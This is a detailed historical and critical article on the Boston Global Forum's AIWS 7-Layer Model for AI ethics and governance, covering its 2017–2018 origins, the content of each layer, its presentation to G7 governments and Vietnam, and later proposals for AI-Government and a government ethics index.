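# The AIWS 7-Layer Model for AI ethics and governance

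## The Boston Global Forum and the origins of the model, 2017 to early 2018

The Boston Global Forum and its sister organisation, the Michael Dukakis Institute, published the AIWS 7-Layer Model, a short framework for governing artificial intelligence (AI), on 25 April 2018. *The AIWS 7-Layer Model to Build Next Generation Democracy* (Dukakis, Choucri and colleagues, 2018) lists seven layers: Charter and Principles; Ethical Frameworks; Standards; Laws and Legislation; International Policies, Conventions, and Norms; Public Services and Policymaking; and Business Applications for All of Society. AIWS stands for Artificial Intelligence World Society, the initiative behind the model. The Forum renamed the initiative AI Wisdom Society in May 2026.

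Almost everything on record about the model's origins comes from these two organisations' press releases and news posts, which sometimes conflict on dates and on who did what. The few outside sources are mainly a 2025 trade article and some pages from the Club de Madrid, an assembly of former heads of state and government that worked with the Forum.

### The Forum, the Institute and their internet code

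Michael Dukakis, governor of Massachusetts from 1975 to 1979 and from 1983 to 1991, was the Democratic candidate who lost the 1988 presidential election. In 2012 he co-founded the Boston Global Forum, a not-for-profit think tank on the peaceful settlement of international disputes, which he chairs. Nguyen Anh Tuan, also a co-founder, is its chief executive. He had earlier founded and edited VietNamNet, a Vietnamese online newspaper. (Some sources print his name as Tuan Anh Nguyen or Tuan Nguyen.) In 2015 the two men set up the Michael Dukakis Institute for Leadership and Innovation as an offshoot of the Forum, focused on cybersecurity and AI, with Nguyen as director. The two bodies share their leaders and often post the same text on both websites, so a claim that appears on both sites is not independently confirmed.

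Before they turned to AI, Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues wrote rules for the internet. *The Ethics Code of Conduct for Cyber Peace and Security (ECCC)* (2015) set out duties for "net citizens", policy makers, IT engineers, businesses, and educators. It was mostly plain moral instruction. Net citizens should be honest and show respect, and policy makers should not spy online on anybody, including other countries. In the far more practical *Ethics Code of Conduct for Cyber Peace and Security (ECCC) version 2.0*, Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues told net citizens to update their software and choose strong passwords. They replaced the ban on all online spying with sixteen existing norms for policy makers, twelve from a United Nations group of experts and four from the G7, a group of large industrial democracies.

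The AI work follows on from this code, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *An Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Both texts address rules to the "citizens" of a technical world, who are people in the internet code and machines in the 7-Layer Model. The model defines an "AI Citizen" as any object with the characteristics of artificial intelligence.

### The founding of AIWS

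The Forum and the Institute have given two starting dates for AIWS. The Michael Dukakis Institute launched the initiative on 22 November 2017, with Dukakis and Nguyen as founders, and the 2018 report uses that date. The Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Summary and Update* (2023) dates AIWS from 12 December 2017. The model's authors had already explained the difference in the first issue of the Institute's magazine, which Nguyen introduced in *Shaping Futures Magazine to Focus on Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*. They wrote that the Institute established AIWS on 22 November and officially announced it at a cybersecurity conference on 12 December. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Agenda of Global Cybersecurity Day Conference* (2017) supports this, with an item for Nguyen to announce the initiative at Harvard that day.

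Dukakis has also written that AIWS originated at a meeting in his home in 2017. *Boston Think Tank Brings Ethical AI Principles into Governance* (Weldon, 2025) reports this from a book foreword without giving a day or month, so the meeting may be the November founding or an earlier one.

It is not obvious what AIWS was at first. Nguyen said in a press release from the Michael Dukakis Institute that it was "not an organization but rather a set of ideas", while "The AIWS 7-Layer Model" described it as a loosely structured cooperative of policymakers, technologists and business leaders. According to the release, the Institute expected contributions from people at organizations including MIT, Google, Intel and Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security. The ministry's inclusion was unexpected, given that the project would soon associate itself with democratic renewal.

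In the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Gov. Michael Dukakis and Tuan Nguyen Launch Artificial Intelligence World Society (AIWS)*, the founders gave the initiative two aims, to reduce the harm AI could do and to promote uses that benefit society. They promised an ethical framework, standards and regulations, models for governing an AI society, and public services built on AI. Most of this became part of the 7-Layer Model. They also promised new models for global education, for judging international conflicts and for fostering a sense of global citizenship, none of which got its own layer. The idea that AI should assist government, as well as be subject to it, was present from the start, and Dukakis hoped that AI might one day help to govern, "unfettered by the influence of wealthy donors".

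The Boston Global Forum first concentrated on AI in 2018, according to its *Issue of 2018* (2018). It gave as reasons several events in the news, namely the use of online bots in the 2016 US presidential election, the crash of a semi-autonomous Tesla in March 2018, and the harvesting of Facebook users' data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The model was published only five months after AIWS was founded.

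During this time the initiative had access to experts in the field. After the conference on 12 December, it held a round table at Harvard whose participants included Patrick Winston, an MIT professor; Ian Goodfellow, a Google researcher; and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. The Institute's magazine credits Tegmark with contributing to the AIWS ethical framework but does not specify his contribution, and he is not among the report's authors.

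Tegmark spoke that day about the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of 23 that came out of a conference of AI researchers held by the Future of Life Institute in California in January 2017. In an interview collected under the Boston Global Forum's *SpaceX Launches First Broadband Internet Satellites*, he picked out three of them, that people should use AI to help and not to harm, that the wealth it creates should be widely shared, and that governments should pay for safety research. The principles also call for avoiding an arms race in AI, as the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *The Asilomar AI Principles* notes. Many similar statements were already in circulation. Roger Clarke, who collected them, dates eight to 2016 and the first ten months of 2017, with issuers including the British Standards Institute, the European Parliament, the Association for Computing Machinery and a Japanese ministry. Hagendorff's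 *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) includes another 2017 set, from the information technology industry. The other landmark besides Asilomar was *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long document first issued in 2016 by IEEE, the world's main professional body for electrical engineers. IEEE expected to use parts of it in its formal process for writing technical standards. Dukakis and colleagues named IEEE, IBM, Harvard's Berkman Center and the MIT Media Lab as sources for their ethics layer, but did not cite Asilomar. Honesty, transparency and respect for human dignity were familiar demands by April 2018. The model is more distinctive in its arrangement, a single sequence that starts with a code of conduct for machines, moves through standards and law to international agreement, and ends with the use of AI by governments and firms.

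### The Club de Madrid and "Next Generation Democracy"

The last three words of the model's full title, "Next Generation Democracy", are the name of a project that the World Leadership Alliance-Club de Madrid launched in September 2014. The Club de Madrid then had 97 members from more than 60 countries, all democratic former presidents and prime ministers. It planned a two-year study of how democracy was faring in each region of the world, with proposals for strengthening it, but the work took longer. Its *Final Insights* (2018) dates the project from late 2014 to early 2018 and describes six regional meetings, including one in San Francisco.

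The Boston Global Forum's *Club de Madrid Hosts Round Table on the Future of Democracy* (2018) dates the San Francisco meeting to the last weekend of February 2018. The Club's president, Vaira Vike-Freiberga, a former president of Latvia who already sat on advisory boards of both the Forum and AIWS, welcomed the delegates. Two former prime ministers of Canada, one of Finland and a former president of Bolivia also took part. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *CEO of The Boston Global Forum Calls for Use of AI* reports that Nguyen urged the delegates at the meeting to work with the heads of Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Apple, and with university scholars, to build Next Generation Democracy on AIWS's ethical principles.

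The Forum joined for a political reason. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS and Next Generation Democracy*, it believed that AI and "analytical thinking" could help democracies withstand nationalist populism and dictatorship. Dukakis and colleagues stated the reason more formally in the report, writing that AIWS developed the model to align the development of AI with the Club's initiative. They then used the phrase in four of the seven layers, on ethics, law, international agreement and public policy.

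The Club's part in writing the model is harder to establish. Just before the April conference, the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS 7-Layer Model to Build Next Generation Democracy* called the model the result of a collaboration between AIWS and the Club. But on 21 April, the Boston Global Forum wrote in *A Valuable Partnership for the Future* (2018) that it looked forward to building the model with the Club. In the published report, Dukakis and colleagues credit the model to AIWS. They describe the Club as a partner in developing AIWS and Vike-Freiberga as co-chair, with Dukakis, of its activities and conferences.

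The Club's final report on Next Generation Democracy mentions neither the Forum nor AIWS. It names two strategic partners, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports elections and democratic institutions. The report lists technology last among seven forces acting on democracy and raises concerns about fake news, echo chambers and digital surveillance, but it does not mention artificial intelligence by name.

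The Club de Madrid confirms the partnership on its website, which describes an "ongoing collaboration" with the Forum on the governance of technology, with a series of discussions and a policy workshop. However, only the Forum and the Institute say that the Club helped make the model. The timing is also odd, because by the Club's dates the project had finished before the model written to support it came out. The project's name seems to have stayed in use after that. In 2019 the Michael Dukakis Institute still described Next Generation Democracy as a current programme of the Club, with events planned that year in Vietnam and Madrid.

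### From draft list to published headings

The Michael Dukakis Institute first published the layers as a bare list in *Seven Layers of AI Ethics* in late February 2018, about two months before the report. It posted the list again as "An Ethical Framework for AI" before a round table in Tokyo on 2 April, and the list took on its final title shortly before the conference of 25 April. The seven entries stayed the same in all three postings, but the published headings changed.

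| Layer | Draft list, February to April 2018 | Published heading, 25 April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charter: charter, concepts | Charter and Principles |
| 2 | Ethics: ethical frameworks, criteria, principles | Ethical Frameworks |
| 3 | Tech: technical management, data governance, algorithm accountability, standards, management of IT experts | Standards |
| 4 | Legislation: law and legislation | Laws and Legislation |
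| 5 | Policy: policy, regulation, convention, norms | International Policies, Conventions, and Norms |
| 6 | Public service: transportation, healthcare, education, justice system | Public Services and Policymaking |
| 7 | Application: application and services | Business Applications for All of Society |

Some of the changes were cosmetic. The word "Principles" moved from the second layer to the first, and the fourth layer hardly changed. The third lost its technical name, though the text under the new heading still covers data governance and accountability. The fifth became explicitly international, which helps to distinguish it from the fourth. In the draft, "regulation" in one layer had overlapped with "legislation" in the next. A mention of business was added to the seventh.

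The sixth layer changed most. In the draft it was a list of four public services. In the published version it is mainly about using AI to advise political leaders by giving them data and suggestions. At the end of the report, Dukakis and colleagues name six future applications of the model, and four of them (AIWS Public Transportation, AIWS Healthcare, AIWS University and AIWS International Court) look like the draft's four services under new names.

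The postings contain no explanation of why the model has seven layers. The number would remind an engineer of the OSI model, the standard textbook description of a computer network, which also has seven numbered layers with an "application layer" at the top. It would have been natural for a group that had come to AI from cybersecurity to borrow the structure, but this is a guess.

### The eight authors

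Dukakis and Nguyen wrote the report with Nazli Choucri, Thomas Patterson, Derek Reveron, Allan Cytryn, David Silbersweig and Alex Jones. It lists all eight without affiliations. MIT's online repository, which holds a copy, lists the same eight and gives 26 April as the date of issue. The version in the Institute's magazine omits only Jones.

Politics and security were the most common backgrounds among the eight. Choucri is a professor of political science at MIT who has worked on international law in cyberspace. Patterson, a political scientist at the Harvard Kennedy School, was the Institute's research director. Reveron taught at the US Naval War College and wrote on cyber defence, and Cytryn was a principal at Risk Masters International, a risk consultancy. Silbersweig chaired the psychiatry department at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, taught at Harvard Medical School, and held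 the title of AI director at the Institute. Dukakis was a politician and Nguyen a former editor. The Forum and the Institute did not give Jones's field alongside the report. All but Jones and Silbersweig had also put their names to the second version of the internet code.

None of the seven with a known post was an AI researcher by profession. The Institute did name several specialists as taking part in its ethical framework, including Goodfellow; Bob Rogers, then chief data scientist for AI at Intel; and Tina Eliassi-Rad of Northeastern University. But its list didn't distinguish the people developing the framework from those publicising it or encouraging others to adopt it.

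## The seven layers as published in April 2018

Dukakis and colleagues start from the premise that humans are, and must remain, ultimately accountable for the development and use of AI. They conclude that people must be able to see how an AI system reasons and decides, because nobody could audit it otherwise. They accept that the world has conflicting goals and values, and call the model "aspirational and even idealistic". They claim only that it gives a baseline for guiding AI and reducing the harm it could do. The model fills a few pages, with at most a few paragraphs on each layer.

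### Layers 1 to 3: rules for AI and standards for its makers

In Layer 1, Dukakis and colleagues argue that AI Citizens, a term that covers anything with AI, need rules of behaviour just as human members of society do, and also need management and supervision. There are four rules:

1. An AI Citizen cannot threaten or put at risk the health, safety, dignity or freedom of any human.
2. It cannot violate the law or social norms of the society in which it operates.
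3. Its design and performance must be transparent enough to expose its behaviour, and to ensure that it will not imperil humans or other AI Citizens or break the law or social norms.
4. It must meet basic standards of auditability and undergo regular audits.

The third rule relies heavily on transparency, which may help someone stop a system from doing harm but does not ensure that anyone will. The rule also protects machines from each other. Malicious software that uses AI meets the definition of an AI Citizen, so on a literal reading, a security program that uses AI should not endanger it.

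Layer 2 requires AI Citizens to behave ethically "by normal human and social standards" and to conform to the ethics codes of the United Nations and UNESCO. Dukakis and colleagues do not name the codes. They list five marks of ethical behaviour: it must be honest, open and transparent; centred on people; respectful of human dignity, privacy and the natural environment; in the service of ethical individuals, groups and governments; and supportive of tolerance. Because a machine does not choose its owner, the duty to serve ethical users would in practice fall on whoever sells or installs it.

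Layer 3 proposes AIWS Standards for the people and organisations that make AI, and a committee to write and promote them. The standards would cover data governance, accountability, development methods and the responsibilities of everyone involved. The committee would also inform governments, corporations and universities, which "are ultimately responsible for achieving ethical AI", about the threats from AI. The report contains no standard that a developer could test a product against.

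The Standards and Practice Committee was due to begin discussing standards for AI Citizens on 4 June 2018. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Standards for an AI Citizen* lists fifteen members, including the AI researchers Goodfellow, Tegmark and Winston, a senior engineer from Hitachi, and seven of the report's eight authors. The Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Standards and Practice Committee* lists 24.

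The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Preparing AIWS Standard for AI citizens* set out the first draft standards. It gives AI Citizens a humanoid body, five senses including taste and smell, and a brain that applies both logic and emotion. They can smile and cry but have no internal organs. Each has an identification number and a brain that can be backed up. A few items, such as making cognitive functions transparent to humans, could apply to ordinary software. The rest describe a robot from fiction and contradict Layer 1, which counts "any object" with AI as a citizen. The institute's *September Conference about AIWS Citizen Ethics and Standards* announced a meeting on the subject at Harvard on 20 September 2018, but the agenda the institute later issued for that day had the title "AI-Government and AI Arms Races and Norms".

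### Layers 4 and 5: law and international agreement

Under Layer 4, AIWS would advise political leaders on laws and regulations, turning the first three layers into legal concepts. The aim is to ensure that nobody uses AI for malicious purposes. Dukakis and colleagues worry most that AI may advance faster than governments can write rules for it. They offer no draft law and take no position on the choices a legislator would face early on, such as whether to license AI systems before use or to rely on lawsuits after something goes wrong.

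Layer 5 would bring the ethics, standards and legislative proposals into international law through treaties and other agreements. Dukakis and colleagues argue that the rules need worldwide acceptance because a single state or group using AI maliciously could pose a significant threat. In this layer they also make the model's most concrete demand, calling on the leaders of all G7 nations to sign an agreement that would ban the development of autonomous AI weapons and require that AI be developed "only for peaceful purposes". On a plain reading, the second requirement would also rule out military AI that is not a weapon, such as software for planning supply routes.

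The G7 is an odd group to choose for preventing an arms race, since neither China nor Russia belongs to it. The agreement makes more sense as a first step towards a wider one. In August, Dukakis told the Associated Press that the United Nations should set up a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology (Flood, 2018, *Former US Presidential candidate*).

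### Layers 6 and 7: government and business

In Layer 6, AI would advise political leaders, though Dukakis and colleagues write that it cannot perform the functions of leadership itself. Dukakis repeated the point in August, when Flood quoted him as saying "you're not going to have machines running the government". The layer places no duties on the leaders who take the advice, such as disclosing it or having it checked. The April text promises that AI advice will ensure "the best decisions possible". *AI World Society and AI-Government* (Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018), which restated the model six months later for a conference in St Petersburg, omits that promise.

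Both versions give two examples of "current AI projects for policymaking", SAM in New Zealand and GROW360 in Japan. Neither was advising political leaders.

SAM, which the report calls "the world's first AI politician", was a chatbot launched in November 2017. The Victoria University of Wellington's *Meet the world's first virtual politician* (2017) describes it as a joint project of the university, the technology company Touchtech and an entrepreneur, Nick Gerritsen. It was meant to talk to voters and learn their opinions. People could message it on Facebook or Twitter, or fill in a survey on its website, but they could ask only about topics from a prepared list. SAM held no office and probably could not legally have run for one, according to an Engadget report quoted in The Week's *World's first virtual politician is here*. It featured in a showcase at a meeting of digitally advanced governments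 in February 2018. One of the researchers hoped that such a system might eventually develop policy.

SAM's design is also hard to reconcile with Layer 2. Touchtech's *Sam* says that the system analysed comments to build a profile of each user, including how "agreeable and open" the person was, and that the profile affected how much that person's opinion counted. The same page promises equal treatment for every New Zealander.

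GROW360 fits even less well, because it was a recruitment tool. In UTEC's *Institution for a Global Society*, an interview published by one of his investors, its creator, Masahiro Fukuhara, says it began as a way to help hire new graduates. Students downloaded an app and asked people who knew them to rate their abilities, while the software checked for unusual input speeds that might indicate cheating. Harvard's *GROW(ing) a platform to improve job placement in Japan* likewise describes a service that matches applicants with employers. Two weeks before the report came out, Fukuhara (2018) presented it in *AI×ビッグデータ活用ツール GROW* as a tool for recruitment and building organisations. He was on the first published list of the Standards and Practice Committee, which may be how the example got into the report.

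Layer 7 covers AI in business and private life, such as self-driving cars, home assistants like Alexa, social media and aviation. AIWS would work with companies on best practices. Dukakis and colleagues write that AI must remain "benevolent and free from risks of misuse, error, or loss of control". No technology is free from the risk of error, so a company could not comply with this as written, and the layer includes no less demanding target.

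### Whether the layers are really layers

In network engineering, "layer" has a fairly strict meaning. ATIS's *Open Systems Interconnection–Reference Model (OSI–RM)* explains that each layer in the OSI model performs a service for the layer above and requests more basic services from the layer below. This lets engineers divide up the work. For example, ITU's *Information technology*, a telecommunications standard, sets out what the network layer provides to the transport layer above it, so people designing the transport layer can ignore how the network layer works inside.

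In the AIWS model, Layer 4 turns Layers 1 to 3 into law, and Layer 5 extends the result internationally. Layers 6 and 7 are fields in which people use AI. The first five layers apply to both fields, and Layer 7 does not build on Layer 6.

Some lower layers also depend on higher ones. An AI Citizen in Layer 1 has to meet standards that the committee would write in Layer 3 and obey laws of the kind that Layer 4 covers. Layer 2 is based on United Nations codes, which are international norms, the subject of Layer 5. In Layer 6, AI helps leaders pass laws about AI, which Layer 4 covers. It seems more accurate to read the model as a checklist of five kinds of rule and two areas of use. The numbering also doesn't show which layer should prevail when two conflict.

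The Michael Dukakis Institute numbered its draft list from the bottom up, as a network engineer would, but neither the draft nor the report mentions computer networks. A direct comparison came only with a different document, AI World Society's *Social Contract for the AI Age* (2020). Its signatories, who included Dukakis, Nguyen and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, likened it to TCP/IP, the rules by which computers communicate over the internet.

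### An example: deciding welfare claims

Suppose a city buys a system from a private firm to decide welfare claims. The system checks each application against income records, then approves or refuses it without a clerk. It wrongly refuses two in every hundred eligible people, mostly those with irregular earnings.

| Layer | What follows for the city's system | What the layer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
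| 1 | It must not endanger claimants' health or dignity, must obey welfare law, and must undergo regular audits | What error rate is acceptable; who does the audits, and how often |
| 2 | It must be honest with claimants and respect their privacy | How much income data it may use; which UN codes apply |
| 3 | The city and the firm are responsible for meeting AIWS Standards | The standards themselves; how the city and the firm divide the responsibility |
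| 4 | Lawmakers should receive advice on turning these duties into law | Any right of appeal or compensation; any penalty |
| 5 | Other countries should adopt the same rules | Who would enforce them against a foreign supplier |
| 6 | Its data could inform the mayor's welfare policy | Whether the layer governs the welfare service at all |
| 7 | The firm should follow best practices | What the practices are; what happens if the firm ignores them |

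Layer 1 would help a claimant most, because someone the system had wrongly refused could cite it to demand an audit. It would be less clear what the city had to show her. Publishing the program's code, publishing statistics on refusals, or giving her a written reason for her own refusal could each count as transparency. She would probably learn nothing useful from the code, but the statistics might reveal the problem with irregular earnings, and a written reason would help her to appeal. The rule against putting anyone's health at risk is no easier to apply. If it is taken literally, a single wrong refusal that left a family short of food would break it, but human clerks make such mistakes too.

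The best defence of these gaps is that the model is a framework, not a statute, and that Layer 4 leaves the details to legislators. Dukakis and Nguyen's circle later filled some of the gaps. In December 2018, the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS Report* called for disclosure of what data a system uses and where it comes from, tools to detect discriminatory effects, and "effective remediation" of harm from data practices. All of this would help the claimant. In the 2020 contract, AI World Society added that businesses must allow independent audits and adopt common rules "with penalties for noncompliance". The proposed enforcer was an alliance of democracies that did not yet exist.

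### AI Citizens and accountable humans

Layer 1 addresses its rules to machines, although the model's first premise is that humans are accountable. A citizen normally has rights and can be held responsible for breaking the law. Under the model, an AI Citizen has no rights of its own, and it cannot pay a fine or feel ashamed. The wording might even let the city blame the system for breaking a rule instead of the officials who bought it.

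Layer 1 can be read as a kind of building code. A rule that a bridge must carry a certain load makes the engineers responsible, not the bridge. Dukakis and colleagues probably meant this, since it fits the opening premise and Layer 3, where they place ultimate responsibility on governments, companies and universities. But a building code also needs somebody to sign for the bridge. When several kinds of organisation are all "ultimately responsible", each can blame the others. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS Report* came closer to addressing this problem in December 2018, with a requirement that "it must be clear where liability lies when systems make mistakes", but it did not specify who would be liable.

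The Forum later changed the meaning of "AI-Citizen". Patterson presented it as a new concept in Washington in June 2019, according to the Boston Global Forum's *AI-Government and AI-Citizen at AI World Government in Washington DC*. The term now meant people who use AI to help them take part in public decisions and hold governments to account. AI World Society's 2020 contract places most of its duties on individuals, governments, businesses and civil society groups, though it still includes "AI assistants" as a fifth centre of power, controlled by their users.

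### Obedience to unjust laws

The second rule of Layer 1 requires AI to respect local law and social norms. This is unobjectionable in many places, but if the law denied welfare to an ethnic minority, the city's system would have to refuse that minority's claims, violating the claimants' dignity. The four rules have no order of priority, so Layer 1 alone does not determine which rule should take precedence.

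Layer 2 avoids this conflict, because if AI may serve only ethical governments, nobody should install the system in that city. This is a reasonable answer, but someone has to decide which governments are ethical. The April report contains no test for that, and a government that discriminates is unlikely to judge itself unethical.

In December 2018, Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues took a firmer position in *AIWS Report about AI Ethics* (2018), arguing that a country cannot cite its own "particularity" as a reason to reject common standards. The closest they came to a test was a proposed index of governments, which the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS Report* divides into transparency, regulation, promotion and implementation. Under regulation, for instance, a government should have laws that forbid it to use AI to disadvantage political opponents. The index would judge governments "by the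 standards of the moment", with stricter expectations later. That is fair to governments new to the subject, but it leaves unclear how badly a government must behave before AI developers should refuse to serve it.

### The plan for 2020

Dukakis and colleagues end the report by saying that all seven layers "will be completed" by 20 February 2020. The report doesn't explain what completion would involve. For Layer 3 it might mean a published set of standards, but it is hard to see how anyone could complete a global consensus in under two years. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Plan 2020 and the Future of the AIWS 7-Layer Model* repeats the promise.

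As next steps, the Standards and Practice Committee was to collect information on threats from AI, bring companies, universities and governments together to prevent them, and publish an index and a report identifying where the threats come from. Another report would cover how well governments, companies, universities and individuals respect ethics codes. The committee would also work with the United Nations towards an "AI Peace Treaty" similar to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and ask AI experts to declare jointly that they would not work on AI weapons.

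The committee was also to "engage in the audit of behaviors and decisions in the creation of AI". This is the closest Dukakis and colleagues come to naming an auditor in the report. The task covers how people create AI, so it might not extend to a welfare system already in use. The committee would also audit against standards it had written itself. Its members included people who worked for Google and Hitachi, and it had no legal power to make a company open its records. Dukakis and colleagues mention no staff or budget for this work. In the October restatement, they kept all seven layers but left out the deadline and the list of next steps.

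## Presentation to governments and additions to the model, 2018 to 2020

### The conferences of 2018 and 2019

The Forum wanted the G7 to take up the model. Dukakis, Choucri and colleagues (2018) issued it under the cover title *The BGF-G7 Summit Report*, and the Forum launched it at a "BGF-G7 Summit Conference" at the Harvard University Faculty Club on 25 April 2018. The conference was the Forum's own event; the G7 held its summit that June in La Malbaie, Quebec. Four days before the launch, the Forum promised in *The 2018 BGF-G7 Summit Conference* (Boston Global Forum, 2018) to give the model to the G7 summit. It listed among its past accomplishments two sets of cybersecurity recommendations named after earlier G7 venues, Ise-Shima and Taormina.

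Dukakis gave the report to David Alward, Canada's consul general in Boston, at Harvard, where Alward had spoken about the coming summit earlier that morning. The Boston Global Forum (2018) called this part of the agenda "Submit to G7-Summit", but a consul general can only forward a document to his government. The Forum published a photograph of the handover but no reply from Ottawa, and it did not say whether the report reached the summit in La Malbaie.

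Many of the other speakers already had ties to the Forum. Vike-Freiberga spoke by video, Tegmark and the Brown University professor John Savage discussed ethics, and Silbersweig presented the seven layers. Walter Langelaar, a co-founder of the New Zealand chatbot SAM, spoke about his "AI politician".

At the end of the morning, Dukakis announced that Angel Gurría, secretary-general of the OECD, would receive the first World Leader in AIWS Award. Gurría sent a video speech, and Mexico's consul general, Emilio Rabasa, accepted the award for him. The Forum gave the award to honour Gurría, so it is not evidence that he or the OECD endorsed the model. The OECD adopted its own AI Principles a year later.

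The Forum repeated the exercise on 25 April 2019 at Loeb House, also at Harvard, as France prepared to host the G7. The French consul general, Arnaud Mentre, talked about France's view of AI, and Dukakis then gave him a new brief. According to the Boston Global Forum's *AIWS-G7 Summit Initiative submitted to the French Government* (2019), the brief had three parts: AI-Government, AI-Citizen and an AI Government Index. The Forum again reported no reply.

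In 2018 AIWS was a set of values and standards for making AI safe, but Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *AIWS-G7 Summit Initiative 2019*, use the name for "the future shape of governance". They argue that people assessing AI had concentrated on jobs and neglected its potential to improve government, and that the G7 countries were well placed to try it. Paul Nemitz, one of the ten authors, was an adviser at the European Commission, though nothing suggests that he signed on its behalf. The layers were still in use, and Nemitz gave a talk at the conference on "Layer 4 of AI World Society", as the agenda lists it (Boston Global Forum, 2019).

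### The strategy for Vietnam

Vietnam showed more interest than Canada or France is known to have shown. On 23 April 2018, two days before the first Harvard conference, its minister of planning and investment, Nguyen Chi Dung, attended a round table on AI and the economy (Michael Dukakis Institute, *AIWS 7-Layer Model and AI Economic Strategy for Vietnam*). According to *Vietnam's breakthrough strategy for AI economy* (Furman, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018), the prime minister had sent him to the United States. Participants discussed whether the Institute could help develop a national AI strategy. The Institute announced in *Building the AI Economic Breakthrough Strategy and Solutions for Vietnam* that it would soon apply the 7-Layer Model to this work. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, would present the result in Hanoi with the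 Forum's chief executive.

The strategy paper, dated 18 July 2018, does not mention the seven layers. Furman and colleagues propose a national data centre, which they call the "brain" of the country's administration, along with AI schools and hospitals. Every citizen would have a digital identity on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, for use with documents such as identity cards and passports. An "AI Innovation Zone" with an "AI Times Square" and a museum would be built in a scenic place, such as the coastal city of Nha Trang. The World Bank and large American companies would fund the plan, but the paper includes no cost estimate.

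Furman and colleagues put "A single party political system and centralized political system" first in the paper's list of Vietnam's advantages. This is strange, because they had just published a model for building Next Generation Democracy. They may have meant only that a centralised state can impose a new system quickly. They also acknowledged the government's faults, including slow decisions, weak personal accountability and inefficient state companies. But the paper doesn't mention democracy or privacy.

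They had an interest in the advice they were giving, because under the plan the Institute would be Vietnam's "bridge" to experts in Boston and would lead the recruitment of foreign talent until Vietnam found someone suitable. They gave three reasons for thinking the plan feasible: Vietnam's working relationship with the Forum and the Institute, some Vietnamese internet projects of the 1990s, and Estonia's success with online government.

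It is unclear whether any of this became policy. Neither the paper nor the Institute's posts about it report that the Vietnamese government adopted the suggestions. In the summary on the Institute's website, Furman and colleagues say only that they hope the government will find them useful. Contact continued in January 2019, when Vietnam's state television and the Forum held a round table with Furman, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Agenda of AI World Society*.

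### AI-Government

The Vietnamese work influenced AIWS itself. Furman and colleagues write that the Institute had developed the principles of "AI-Government" for Vietnam in June 2018. In October, Dukakis and colleagues presented AI-Government as a general proposal in an appendix to their paper for the symposium in St Petersburg. The appendix includes an instruction to collect data from the "Party Office, National Assembly", which seems to be left over from the work for Vietnam. Vietnam's legislature is called the National Assembly, and it would be odd for the state in a multiparty democracy to collect data from one party's office.

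Dukakis and colleagues distinguish AI-Government from e-government, in which agencies use computers and the internet to perform better. In AI-Government, AI would also assist decisions in all critical public functions, including the evaluation of officials. They say that two of the seven layers concern AI-Government but do not name them, though Layer 6, on public services and policymaking, must be one.

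The core would be a National Decision Making and Data Center in the office of the president or prime minister, linked to every ministry and collecting data from provinces, cities, villages and schools. If a village school reported its attendance, the Center could combine this with local employment records, find that children drop out when their parents lose work, and recommend more support for those families. It could also compare the district with its neighbours and report that the official in charge was doing badly.

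Nguyen described the same design at the AI World conference on 4 December 2018, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Concepts of AIWS 7-Layer Model and AI-Government*. The Boston Global Forum returned to the design in its *Issue of 2019* (2019). The October paper and the Institute's account of his talk both include an assurance that the Center would guide human decisions, not replace them.

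The October paper weakens that assurance by also calling for automated public services, including systems for collecting revenue and allocating public housing, without specifying which decisions a person must make or review. Even an official who makes the final decision might hesitate to overrule the Center's recommendation if the Center also evaluates him.

Having a human in charge does not protect anyone's privacy either. Layer 2 requires AI to respect privacy, and Layer 1 forbids it to put a person's dignity or freedom at risk. Yet Dukakis and colleagues set no limit on what the Center may collect, how long it may keep the data, or who may search it. A patient who told a public clinic about a mental illness would not know whether the tax office could find out. One successful break-in might expose records from every ministry. The worst danger is that the head of government, who would control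 the system, could use it against officials and legislators who opposed him. The model's main safeguard is the audit requirement in Layer 1, but Dukakis and colleagues changed "regular audits" to "audits" in the same paper and did not propose an auditor independent of the president or prime minister.

There is a reasonable case for sharing data between agencies, which can spare people from filling in the same form repeatedly. Judging officials by results may also be fairer than judging them by their connections. The October paper also includes feedback from civil society. But a government can share data without storing it all in one place. Estonia, which Furman and colleagues held up as an example, leaves records with the agencies that collect them and connects the databases through an exchange system.

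### The Government AIWS Ethics and Practices Index

Six weeks after the symposium, on 3 December 2018, Dukakis and colleagues proposed an index for measuring how far governments respect human values in their use of AI. It had four categories:

- **Transparency:** the government promotes and practises openness about data, algorithms and the purposes of AI.
- **Regulation:** its laws require public agencies to use AI responsibly, restrict harmful private uses, and forbid using AI against political opponents.
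- **Promotion:** it invests in AI that serves shared human values, and not in autonomous weapons, propaganda or social control.
- **Implementation:** it enforces its own rules seriously, follows international law, and develops AI in line with democracy and human rights.

A country that built the national data centre without a law to protect the opposition should therefore lose marks under Regulation. The shorter version in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *The concept and criteria of the AIWS Ethics and Practices Index* leaves out the references to social control, democracy and human rights.

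Dukakis and colleagues did not say how many points each category was worth or what would earn them. They added a list of criteria. An assessor could check some of these, such as whether a government publishes its spending on AI. Another criterion was the question "What are the core ethical values of AI to be?", but assessors would need an answer to that before they could score governments on ethics.

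The plan to judge governments "by the standards of the moment" would have made scores hard to compare across years. A country that passed one good law in 2019 and then did nothing might score well at first and badly in 2022 only because the standard had changed. Readers would need to know how much it had changed, and the plan included no way to record that.

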